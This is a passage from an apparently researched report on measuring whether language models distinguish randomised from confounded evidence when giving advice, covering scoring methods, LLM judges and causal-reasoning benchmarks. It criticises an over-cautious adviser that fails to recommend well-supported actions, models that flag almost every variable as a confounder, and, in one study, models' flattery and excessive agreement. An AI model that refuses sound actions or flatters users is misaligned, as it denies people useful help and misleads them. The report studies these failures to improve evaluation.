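The main score is evidence sensitivity, which is how much more often an adviser recommends acting on randomised evidence than on confounded evidence showing an equally large difference:

evidence sensitivity = P(recommends acting | randomised) − P(recommends acting | confounded)

Here are three hypothetical advisers.

| Adviser | Recommends acting on randomised evidence | Recommends acting on confounded evidence | Evidence sensitivity |
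|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Wary | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The wary adviser is more cautious than the eager one but no better at distinguishing interventional from correlational evidence. It fails to recommend 90% of the actions that a trial supports, and this over-caution is as much an error as acting on a spurious correlation. A test with only confounded cases would not reveal this error, so the wary adviser would look best.

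If half the cases are randomised and acting is right only in those, the eager and wary advisers each give the right advice 52.5% of the time, and the discerning adviser 85%. Other measures, such as the odds ratio, separate the eager and wary advisers slightly. Randomised evidence multiplies the odds of a recommendation to act by 1.6 for the eager adviser, 2.1 for the wary one and 36 for the discerning one. The simple difference between the rates of recommending action with and without randomised evidence is easier to interpret, as long as researchers also report both rates.

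An adviser may also warn about confounding often without distinguishing the cases where it is present. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models which variables were confounders in data from an old heart drug trial. When asked one way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview labelled about 90% of all the variables as confounders, including nearly as high a share of those that experts had ruled out. Researchers should therefore also measure how much more often caveats appear in the version with confounded evidence than in the other version.

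### Scoring by consequences

Evidence sensitivity gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose an employee's good health at year end is worth $1,000 to the employer, and coaching costs $50. If coaching raises the chance of good health by 10 percentage points, it gains the employer an average of $100 − $50 = $50 per person. If coaching has no effect, the employer loses $50 per person, and if it lowers the chance by 10 points, the employer loses an average of $150.

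All three worlds can produce the same 62% and 38% with different amounts of confounding. If the worlds are equally likely, always acting loses an average of $50 per person, and never acting yields $0. Acting only in worlds where coaching helps would gain an average of about $17, but no adviser can do this from the correlation alone because the prompt is identical in all three. The best available advice is therefore not to act. A fair score uses the average payoff across the worlds that fit the evidence, since scoring advice in just one world would reward lucky guesses.

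We can compare the three advisers in dollars. If a trial shows a 24-point benefit, acting on it yields $240 − $50 = $190 per person. Acting on the confounded version of the case loses $50 per person on average.

| Adviser | Average payoff, half of cases confounded | Average payoff, 90% of cases confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | $64.25 | −$21.15 |
| Discerning | $80.50 | $8.10 |
| Wary | $8.25 | −$0.35 |

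When half the cases are confounded, the eager adviser earns almost eight times as much as the wary one, even though both have the same evidence sensitivity. This is because missing a well-supported programme costs $190, while acting on a misleading correlation costs only $50 on average. When nine in ten cases are confounded, the eager adviser loses money and the wary one roughly breaks even. The payoffs depend on the mix of cases, so that mix should resemble the one in users' questions.

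### When a trial pays

A trial is valuable if its result could change the decision. Let Vᵢ be the payoff per person from acting in world i, and pᵢ the probability of that world. The most that a trial can be worth per person, before its own costs, is

Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, Vᵢ) − max(0, Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ)

The first term is the average payoff if the employer learns which world it is in and acts only if acting makes money there. The second is the payoff from acting now or never acting, whichever is higher. In the coaching example, the formula gives about $17 − $0 = $17 per person. A perfect trial that cost $5,000 would therefore pay for itself if its result guided the decision for more than 300 people.

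Real trials are less favourable. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs about 385 people in each group. Coaching one of these groups loses $50 a person on average, or about $19,000 in total. The value of the result for everyone else also falls, from about $17 to $13 a person, because the trial will sometimes miss a real benefit and occasionally lead the employer to adopt useless coaching. With the $5,000 running cost, the trial is worth its cost only if the company has more than about 2,650 staff.

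A company with 20,000 staff should therefore run the trial, while one with 1,000 should not buy coaching. An adviser that recommends a trial in every confounded case will sometimes be wrong, and a test that always gives credit for recommending more research will miss these errors. The prompt should state how many people the decision affects and roughly what a trial would cost.

### Acting on a correlation alone

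Without a trial, acting is reasonable if the expected effect times the value of a good outcome exceeds the cost. Even free coaching does not meet this condition in the three equally likely worlds, because the possible harm cancels the possible benefit and the average payoff is zero.

Now suppose the employer can rule out harm, and that a 10-point benefit and no effect are equally likely. The expected effect is 5 points, worth $50. If coaching costs $5, it yields an average net gain of $45 a person. Even a perfect trial would raise that gain by only $2.50 a person, so a small company should go ahead on the correlation alone.

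It also helps if the employer can reverse the decision, but only if it can tell whether coaching works. Return to the three equally likely worlds and the $50 cost, and suppose that costs and benefits build up evenly over the year. After a fraction f of the year, the employer learns the true effect and continues only if coaching helps. The average payoff is

−50f + (50/3)(1 − f)

This is positive when f is less than 1/4, so starting now is better than never starting if the answer arrives within three months. A person trying a new pillow for a stiff neck may well learn quickly enough. An employer watching its staff's health probably won't, because without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of coaching from everything else that affects health.

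The test should include some cases where acting on confounded evidence is right. Otherwise, an adviser could get full marks by rejecting all observational evidence. These cases need to include what people know about possible harms. If the probabilities are debatable, researchers can keep only the cases where every reasonable choice of probabilities leads to the same advice.

### Checking the judge

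A large test produces thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model, known as a judge, to code them. Before relying on its codes, they need to check that it detects the differences that matter.

Chen and colleagues asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When an edit changed only the format, tone or word order, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When human readers confirmed that an edit had changed the claim itself, the judges changed their verdict only 32% of the time, and this fell to 21% when the edit removed a hedge such as "may". Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the edits that changed the claim.

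Telling "start coaching" from "do not start coaching" should be easier than coding caveats. Researchers can test their judge by making small edits to real answers, such as deleting the caveat or reversing the recommendation, and checking that the code it assigns changes. The code should stay the same when they change only the formatting.

They should also compare the judge with human coders, and raw agreement is a poor measure for this. If 90% of answers recommend acting, a judge that codes every answer as "act" agrees with the humans 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

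κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. For the judge that always codes "act", both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

Correcting agreement for chance can lower it substantially. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Two of the judges gave highly consistent verdicts when asked again but were strongly biased by the order of the answers, so consistency does not establish accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a median agreement of 83% between judges and experts across 13 studies, which is hard to interpret without kappa.

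Human coders also disagree with one another, so the agreement between them is a realistic standard for a judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts. On one of its three scores, kappa was 0.77 between judge and experts, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts.

A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a correlation with human grades does not reveal this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for such errors. Let q₁ be the share of recommendations to act that the judge codes correctly, and q₀ the share of all other answers that it correctly codes as something else. If the true rate of recommendations to act is θ, the judge will on average report

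p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate, (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the discerning adviser's rates of 90% and 20% appear as 84% and 42%. Its evidence sensitivity shrinks from 70 points to 42 because the judge's errors multiply every difference between rates by 0.6. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with a judge this accurate, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-coded answers, even with an unlimited number of test answers.

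This calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. If the judge sees a trial in the prompt, it might be more likely to label ambiguous advice as "act", which would make the adviser look more sensitive to the evidence than it is. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the advice. They should also estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each version, since the advice itself may mention the trial.

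### Counting scenarios, not answers

A scenario is a story with its own action, outcome and confounder. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times to measure how much an adviser's answers vary. But 100 answers to a scenario about coaching reveal little about whether the adviser would notice confounding in a question about fertiliser or schools.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With m answers per scenario, researchers divide the total number of answers by the design effect:

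1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ measures how similar answers to the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 answers spread over 20 scenarios give about as much information as 39 independent answers, compared with about 182 if they are spread over 100 scenarios. At this ρ, repeating the 20 scenarios more times could never raise the equivalent number of independent answers above 40.

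*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. The responses carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects remained after correction.

Near-copies of a scenario, such as one that only changes "coaching" to "mentoring", don't help much either. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) warns that similar prompts add little information and make results look more certain than they are.

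*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing paired differences when the same items appear in several conditions. In this test, researchers would calculate evidence sensitivity within each scenario, averaging over repeated answers, then average across scenarios and use the spread between them to calculate the margin of error. With 40 scenarios and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the average. That is narrow enough to distinguish the discerning adviser from the eager one, but researchers would need about 140 scenarios to distinguish the eager adviser's sensitivity of 5 points from zero.

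## What causal reasoning benchmarks show about language models

Researchers have built many benchmarks, or sets of questions with known answers, to test whether language models can reason about causes. The questions test abilities that an adviser needs, such as predicting the result of an action or spotting a factor that could explain a correlation, but few of them ask for advice. A model that can't do these things when asked directly will probably give bad advice on unfamiliar topics. Even a model that can may fail to do them when a user simply asks what to do.

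### A question from CLadder

Jin, Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known of these benchmarks, CLadder, in 2023. It covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy and contains 10,112 questions in the version that *Causals* (2026) describes. A program picks a causal diagram, a type of question and some probabilities, works out the answer, and writes the problem in English. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

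One interventional question, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, use as an example, is about cholera. Poverty affects both whether people like spicy food and whether they catch cholera, but nobody has recorded who is poor. People's water company affects whether they like spicy food, and liking spicy food affects cholera. The figures are:

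| | Local water company | Other water company |
|---|---|---|
| Likes spicy food | 50% | 45% |
| Catches cholera | 64% | 66% |

The model has to decide whether liking spicy food lowers the chance of cholera. It can't adjust for poverty, which is unobserved. But in this imaginary world the water company has nothing to do with poverty, and it can affect cholera only by changing people's taste for spicy food. Statisticians call such a factor an instrument. Customers of the other company are 5 points less likely to like spicy food and 2 points more likely to catch cholera, so the estimated effect of liking spicy food is

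(0.66 − 0.64) / (0.45 − 0.50) = −0.40

or a 40-point reduction in the chance of cholera. The correct answer is yes. Strictly, this ratio equals the average effect only under a further assumption, for instance that spicy food has the same effect on everyone.

Jin and colleagues also devised CausalCoT, a prompting method that takes a model through such questions in six steps. The model first writes down the causal diagram, then identifies the type of question and puts it in symbols, here P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Next it collects the probabilities given in the prompt, derives a formula that uses only those probabilities, and does the arithmetic. Deriving the formula is the hard part of the cholera question, and a model that skips this step may compare people who like spicy food with people who don't.

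*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) quotes the original 2023 CLadder results, in which GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0%. CausalCoT raised GPT-4's score to about 70%. The method would help an adviser less than this gain suggests, because its first step, drawing a causal diagram, is easy in CLadder, where the prompt lists every arrow. An employer who asks about coaching provides no diagram, so the adviser would have to think of exercise on its own to draw one.

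### What a high CLadder score means

Models now do much better. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models released over several years on 9,866 new questions generated with CLadder's program. "With reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

| Model | All questions | Treatment-effect questions | Backdoor questions |
|---|---|---|---|
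| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 92.4% |
| Random forest (not a language model) | 86.8% | 96.8% | 62.2% |

GPT-4 already correctly answered nearly all treatment-effect questions, which are about causal effects. Models have improved far more on backdoor questions, which are about whether to compare two groups as a whole or separately at each level of a third factor. An adviser has to make a similar judgement about coaching and exercise. But there are only 74 backdoor questions, so the margins of error are about 5 to 11 points.

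Clarke and colleagues doubt that the high scores come from causal reasoning. Many of CLadder's treatment-effect questions give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and a model can get nearly all of them right by checking which is larger. An adviser that did the same with the employer's figures would recommend coaching because 62% is more than 38%. A model can therefore often answer CLadder's questions correctly by treating a correlation as a causal effect, which is the mistake an adviser most needs to avoid.

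The random forest in the table is a simple statistical classifier that relied only on such shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues trained it on superficial features of CLadder questions, such as their length, their first two probabilities and whether they contained certain phrases. It then answered 87% of other CLadder questions correctly. It did much worse on backdoor questions, perhaps because they are harder to answer by shortcut or because it had so few of them to learn from.

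Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that models should need to answer the questions. Without the causal diagram and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without some or all of the probabilities, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These results are stronger evidence of flaws in CLadder than of flaws in the models. If comparing two probabilities is enough to answer a question, a model that reasons well could also answer it without the diagram. Some answers don't depend on the probabilities either. In the collider bias questions, the correct answer is always that one variable does not affect the other. A model that understood colliders would know this without any numbers.

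Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. They showed that this is possible by training four open models on 2,000 CLadder examples, which raised their scores from 52–64% to over 80%. But nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-5.5 learned to answer the questions this way.

Clarke and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and other leading models scored about 50% on CounterBench, a benchmark of counterfactual questions, when the prompt asked for a one-word answer. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the far smaller Qwen3-4B scored 67.6% on the same benchmark. Qwen3-4B is unlikely to be the better reasoner, so the one-word limit probably explains much of the difference.

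Dai and colleagues also checked 50 CLadder questions for errors and found problems with 8. They considered five ambiguous and two unanswerable, and one had the wrong answer. At least one of the "unanswerable" questions looks answerable, though. In it, jyka affects kwox only through yupt, and the chance of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The effect through yupt must therefore be zero, as CLadder's answer key implies.

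### Questions that need an intervention

Dai and colleagues call a question "causally naive" if a model can answer it correctly with a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy. A question about an intervention is naive, for example, if nothing confounds the cause and the outcome, because the observed difference then equals the effect. When they generated intervention and counterfactual questions without controlling for this, 57.9% were naive. They reduced the share to 37.9% in their benchmark, UniCo. The open model Qwen3-8B got 29.3% of the naive questions right and 17.1% of the others.

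One of the harder questions concerns a research aircraft that may carry a dust collector. An extra sensor affects both whether the crew deploys the collector and whether the mission produces useful data. The sensor is on board for 12.9% of flights, and the chances of useful data are:

| | Collector deployed | Collector not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sensor | 56.4% | 71.6% |
| With the sensor | 72.8% | 63.3% |

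The adjustment formula weights each row by how common it is among all flights. It gives a 58.5% chance of useful data if the crew always deploys the collector and 70.5% if it never does, so deploying it lowers the chance by 12 points. Qwen3-8B answered that deploying it raises the chance by 10.8 points, which would lead an adviser to recommend the wrong action.

Dai and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's error to mixing observation with intervention, but its answer was wrong as a correlation as well as a causal effect. The other figures in the question imply that flights with the collector deployed are about 8 percentage points less likely to produce useful data. Even the raw correlation therefore favours leaving it undeployed, and a model that simply reported the observed difference would have done better.

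Scores for a more recent model also suggest that calculation is part of the problem. GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, got 58% of UniCo's treatment-effect questions right, but only 39% of the questions about the observed difference. If its main weakness were treating interventions as observations, it should have done better on the observed-difference questions. It also got only 36% right when asked whether a causal effect can be determined from the available information, which is more worrying for advice. Stronger models with reasoning would probably do better than this small one.

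### Corr2Cause

An adviser often has to recognise that the evidence doesn't settle what causes what. Corr2Cause (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with more than 200,000 examples. Each example lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, sometimes with a third variable held fixed, and then makes a causal claim. The model has to say whether the claim follows. Letters replace familiar variable names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

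A benchmark question about coaching might state that coaching, exercise and good health are all correlated, but that coaching and health are not correlated among people who exercise equally. Exercise could be a confounder, or coaching could improve health by getting people to exercise. Both explanations fit the facts, so it doesn't follow that coaching improves health or that it has no effect.

Most claims in Corr2Cause don't follow, so a model could get a high accuracy by always answering no. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model finds):

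F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If one claim in six were valid, a model that labels every claim valid would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, for an F1 of about 29%. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports a score of 29.1% for GPT-4.

Open models were not much better in 2026. Dai and colleagues report 34.5% for Qwen3-32B and 33.3% for Olmo 3.1-32B. Training on UniCo raised the smaller Qwen3-4B from 32.3% to 47.7%. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, and the Qwen models ran without extended reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 or its successors would score.

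Even a perfect score on Corr2Cause wouldn't show that a model can recommend the right action. A model may correctly answer that the causal claim about coaching doesn't follow from the evidence, but the employer still has to decide whether to buy the coaching, run a trial or do nothing.

### From seeing and doing to intervention effects

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a version of Waldmann and Hagmayer's seeing-versus-doing task. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3, unlike people, did poorly at working out what interventions imply. Kasetty and colleagues then used the same idea to build a larger test that doesn't require calculating probabilities.

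Their prompts give a small causal diagram in words, state that someone has set one variable to a particular value, and ask whether one variable still causes a change in another. Let C be 1 if a chain of arrows leads from the first variable to the second, and 0 if not. The intervention effect is

C(original diagram) − C(diagram after the intervention)

The value is 1 if the intervention breaks the connection and 0 if it leaves the connection unchanged. A model gets credit only if it is right about both the original connection and whether the intervention changes it.

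In the coaching example, exercise affects who joins, and both exercise and coaching may affect health. If the employer assigns coaching by lottery, exercise no longer affects who gets it, so the intervention effect for the connection between exercise and coaching is 1. Exercise still affects health, so the intervention effect for that connection is 0. A model that just repeats the arrows in the prompt gets the second case right and the first wrong.

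GPT-3.5 had trouble with such changes. When the intervention was on the outcome in the diagram with a confounder, GPT-3.5 was right in 47% of cases where the connection remained and 20% of cases where it didn't. GPT-4 was right every time in both kinds of case. Kasetty and colleagues used only 15 sets of variable names for each diagram, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

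Kasetty and colleagues also checked whether models fall back on familiar causal facts when an intervention makes them irrelevant. For example, altitude affects temperature, but if someone sets the temperature directly, altitude no longer affects it. GPT-4 answered every simple two-variable question of this kind correctly, and the GPT models generally did no worse with familiar causal relations than with variables named by random letters. By 2024, then, the best models could identify which arrows an intervention removes from a causal diagram when they were given the diagram. An adviser must also decide which causal conclusions a diagram allows, which Kasetty and colleagues note their test does not cover.

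### CausalPitfalls

Some tests require models to analyse data themselves. Du and colleagues built their main benchmark, CausalPitfalls, from 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows. They scored ten models in two ways. In direct prompting, the model reads the raw data and answers. In the code-assisted protocol, it writes a program to analyse the data and then answers using the output.

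The confounding category has two kinds of task. In one, a drug harms both young and old patients but appears to help overall, because age affects both who takes it and who recovers. To get full marks, the model must mention the confounder, describe the results in each age group and explain that the overall figures are misleading. A model that relies on the overall figures gets no marks. The other kind tests whether the model notices selection bias.

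| Model | Confounding score, direct | Confounding score, with code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 5% |

Writing code helped the better models, probably because they no longer had to estimate rates by reading hundreds of rows. It didn't help Mistral 7B, which often wrote programs that failed. A good model may therefore give worse advice when a user pastes a spreadsheet into a chat than when the user lets it run an analysis.

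Each question also comes in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. The easiest version names the confounder, includes an instruction to adjust for it and mentions Simpson's paradox, the reversal that occurs in the drug example. The hardest contains only an instruction to evaluate whether the treatment causally affects the outcome. Across all categories, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest version to 18% on the hardest with direct prompting, and from 57% to 33% with code.

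The fall in scores may overstate how often models miss the confounder. The easiest prompt asks for adjusted rates and a recommendation, so a model is more likely to write down what the graders are looking for. With the hardest prompt, a model could notice the confounder, give a brief correct answer and lose marks for leaving out the details. Separate scores for the conclusion and the explanation would show how much of the fall this explains.

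Models can also infer confounding or bias where there is none. Du and colleagues gave them real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a somewhat higher success rate than women. All the models they tested attributed the gap to gender bias or Simpson's paradox, although a careful analysis supports neither. An adviser that looks for hidden explanations also has to consider whether a difference is due to chance.

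The models tested in CausalPitfalls are now old. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out causal analyses of data, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of its attempts, and the next six models passed between 67% and 79%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a low score from 2025 is weak evidence about what the best model can do with data in late 2026.

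### Psychology tasks for models

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares four models with people on a task from psychology in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. This structure is called a collider because the arrows from both causes meet at the effect.

Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time, and either is enough to produce the effect. If we know only that the effect occurred, the chance that the first cause is present is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. If we then learn that the second cause is present, the chance falls back to 50%, because the second cause already explains the effect. People tend to lower their estimates too little. They also tend to treat the two causes as related even when they know nothing about the effect.

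GPT-3.5 often gave poor answers, while GPT-4o and Claude were often closer to the correct pattern than people were. In a later study of about 30 models, Dettki and colleagues found that most did not share the typical human biases. The models also treated the stated causes more like strict rules, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Allowing for other causes makes people less accurate in a puzzle that lists every cause, but it also leads them to wonder who chose to take a supplement when they are asked about its effects.

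Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler skill in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*. In a contingency-judgement task, participants see how often an outcome occurs with and without a possible cause, then rate how effective the cause is. For example, 60 of 80 patients who take a drug recover, as do 15 of the 20 who don't. The recovery rate is 75% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think the drug works. People often still rate such a drug as effective, perhaps because they notice the 60 patients who took it and recovered. Psychologists call this error a causal illusion.

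Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which patients recovered at the same rate with or without treatment, and every model they tested tended to rate the treatments as at least somewhat effective. In an adviser, this would be a more basic failure than overlooking a confounder, because the data contain no correlation to explain.

The rating scale probably exaggerates the problem. It starts at zero, so uncertainty about a useless drug can only make a model's rating too high. A model that rates a useless drug 20 out of 100 might still advise against buying it, just as most of Nichols and Danks's students chose the right fertiliser despite their inaccurate ratings. A direct test would give models the same figures and ask whether to take the drug.

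### The "causal parrots" dispute

Researchers disagree about what these results show about language models. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that models can talk about causes without being able to reason causally, because their training text is full of causal statements. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, describe this as imitating reasoning by repeating facts from the training data. Others think strong models can now work out the effects of interventions in situations they have never seen.

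Tests on familiar topics can't show whether a model is reasoning about cause and effect or remembering a textbook. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models could identify cause and effect in well-known pairs, such as altitude and temperature, with up to 96% accuracy, but either explanation fits that result. The results with drink labels more clearly favour the view that models repeat what they have learned, since two of the models relied on the names instead of the data.

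Training experiments also give sceptics some support. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CDCR, a dataset built partly from CLadder questions. The model's CLadder score rose from 71% to 82%, but its score on a test of counterfactual questions about code fell from 59% to 32%. A model that had learned to reason about causes in general should not have become so much worse at a related task.

But when Dai and colleagues trained the same model on UniCo, which has more varied questions, it improved on all seven outside benchmarks, by about 10 points on average. This suggests that models can learn something more general than one benchmark's patterns. Remembered facts also don't easily explain GPT-5.5's CLadder scores. Clarke and colleagues found that it scored 94.1% on questions with made-up words and 95.2% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary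 ones. GPT-4's success with random letters in Kasetty and colleagues' test is similarly hard to attribute to remembered facts.

Some apparent failures also come from how answers are marked. In a study by He and colleagues, models wrote the formula for a causal question, and the researchers checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the official one. Mistral 7B scored 58% when its formula had to match exactly and 94% when any equivalent formula counted. The model had often set up the problem correctly, though this test didn't measure whether it would have got the final answer right.

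The strongest models therefore seem to do more than repeat causal facts, but they may still solve many benchmark questions by shortcuts that won't work elsewhere. Less structured questions also remain difficult. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) required models to write out the long-run consequences of an imagined change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all the models were far from perfect.

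For advice, whether a model applies its causal reasoning ability to the user's evidence matters more than which side is right. Even a model that reasons well might recommend a useless supplement because it did not check why the people who took the supplement were healthier.

### Telling the model what to look for

None of these benchmarks can show whether a model would think to ask about causation on its own, because their prompts already raise the subject. Okumura notes that CLadder's questions include the causal diagram and the numbers. In Corr2Cause, the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from correlations, and Kasetty and colleagues' prompts state that an intervention has taken place. The collider tasks describe the causes, and in the contingency task the model must judge how effective a treatment is. Even the hardest prompt in CausalPitfalls contains the word "causally".

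Such a prompt makes it clear that the question is about causes, and often which factors to consider. CausalPitfalls scores fall steeply as these hints are removed, which suggests that the hints matter, although the marking may account for some of the fall. An employer who asks whether to buy coaching gives even fewer hints than the hardest of those prompts, and Okumura found that models give fewer causal caveats when the user asks for advice.

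## What language models recommend when a user asks for advice

Okumura made the most direct attempt to test whether models that can spot a doubtful correlation still mention the problem when a manager asks for help. Four leading models nearly always gave specific causal caveats in an academic analysis but rarely in practical advice. However, most of the practical requests left out the evidence, which may explain much of the difference.

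### Two experiments on business advice

In May 2026, Okumura tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, on six scenarios about organisations that had adopted generative AI. In each scenario, something changed when the organisation adopted AI, but AI may not have caused it. For example, consultants at one firm wrote reports 40% faster after getting AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. In another scenario, a department with AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because it adopted the agents as part of a plan to cut meetings.

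Each scenario had two prompts. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and say whether the data showed that AI was responsible. In the practical prompt, someone at a company asked for help with a task such as planning the introduction of AI or presenting it to the board. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 answers.

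Claude Opus 4.7 then scored every answer from 0 to 3.

| Score | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reservation about causation | "You should adopt it" |
| 1 | A vague reservation | "Please consider carefully" |
| 2 | A specific alternative explanation | "There may be confounders" |
| 3 | The limits of the evidence, such as the lack of a control group | "A randomized comparison is needed" |

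Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as maintaining "causal caution". In a second experiment, the models answered the practical prompts again in new sessions. After each answer, Okumura sent one more line: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

The table shows how often each model gave a specific caveat.

| Model | Experiment 1, academic | Experiment 1, practical | Experiment 2, first answer | Experiment 2, after reconsidering |
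|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Most of the revised answers mentioned confounders or control groups, although the added line mentions neither. Okumura concludes that the models can express caution about causal claims, but that requests for practical help suppress it.

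### What the practical prompts left out

The method section states that both prompts in each scenario had identical statistical content, but the full prompts in Appendix C show that this was true of only one scenario. In the other five, the practical prompt did not report any result.

In one academic prompt, firms that used AI to prepare for management meetings made decisions 25% faster. In the practical version, the user wants to propose to the board that AI can make decisions more efficient and asks how to explain this effectively. In another practical prompt, a supervisor has already ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user wants an implementation plan.

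Leaving the figures out of the practical prompt made its information different from the academic prompt's, because every answer came from a new session and a model answering the practical prompt had never seen the academic one. According to the appendix, Okumura omitted the figures deliberately, reasoning that repeating them would change the information in the prompt instead of just the framing, and that the evidence remained a "shared background" to both prompts.

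A model can't warn that a correlation may be misleading if the prompt doesn't include the correlation. It could still question the user's assumption that AI speeds up decisions, and a good adviser probably should before helping to write a board presentation, but that is different from judging evidence correctly. The scoring scale also fits these prompts poorly, because it defines a score of 0 as treating "the presented correlation" as causal.

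The results for the practical prompts divide almost perfectly between the scenario that kept its figure and the five that did not.

| Practical prompt | Result included? | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to judge whether to adopt AI | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Five requests for a plan or pitch | No | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

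In the one scenario where both prompts contained the figure, three of the four models gave a specific caveat every time, whether the request was academic or practical. Gemini's rate was between 10 and 60 percentage points lower on the practical prompt. The range is wide because it is inferred from Gemini's overall academic total of 55 caveats in 60 answers, which implies at least five in the ten answers for this scenario. The rate of 1 in 200 for plans and pitches comes entirely from prompts without evidence.

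Okumura suggests that requests for action suppress caution, which would also explain this pattern. The only prompt that kept its figure is also the only one that asks an open question, "How should we judge this?", while the others ask for help with something the user already intends to do. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the answers. The explanation may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the figure. A better test would ask for a judgement, a plan and a pitch about the same firm, each with and without the 40% figure. If caveats were also rare in plans based on the figure, Okumura's explanation would look much stronger.

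The very small p-values, some around 10⁻²⁴, don't help decide between them. They were calculated as if the 60 answers in each condition were independent, although Okumura acknowledges that repeated answers to one prompt are not completely independent. For each practical prompt, GPT-5.5 gave specific caveats in either all ten answers or none, so its 60 answers carry about as much information as six. Caveats disappeared in five scenarios and stayed the same in one. If each of the five had been equally likely to change in either direction, all five would have changed in the same direction about 6% of the time.

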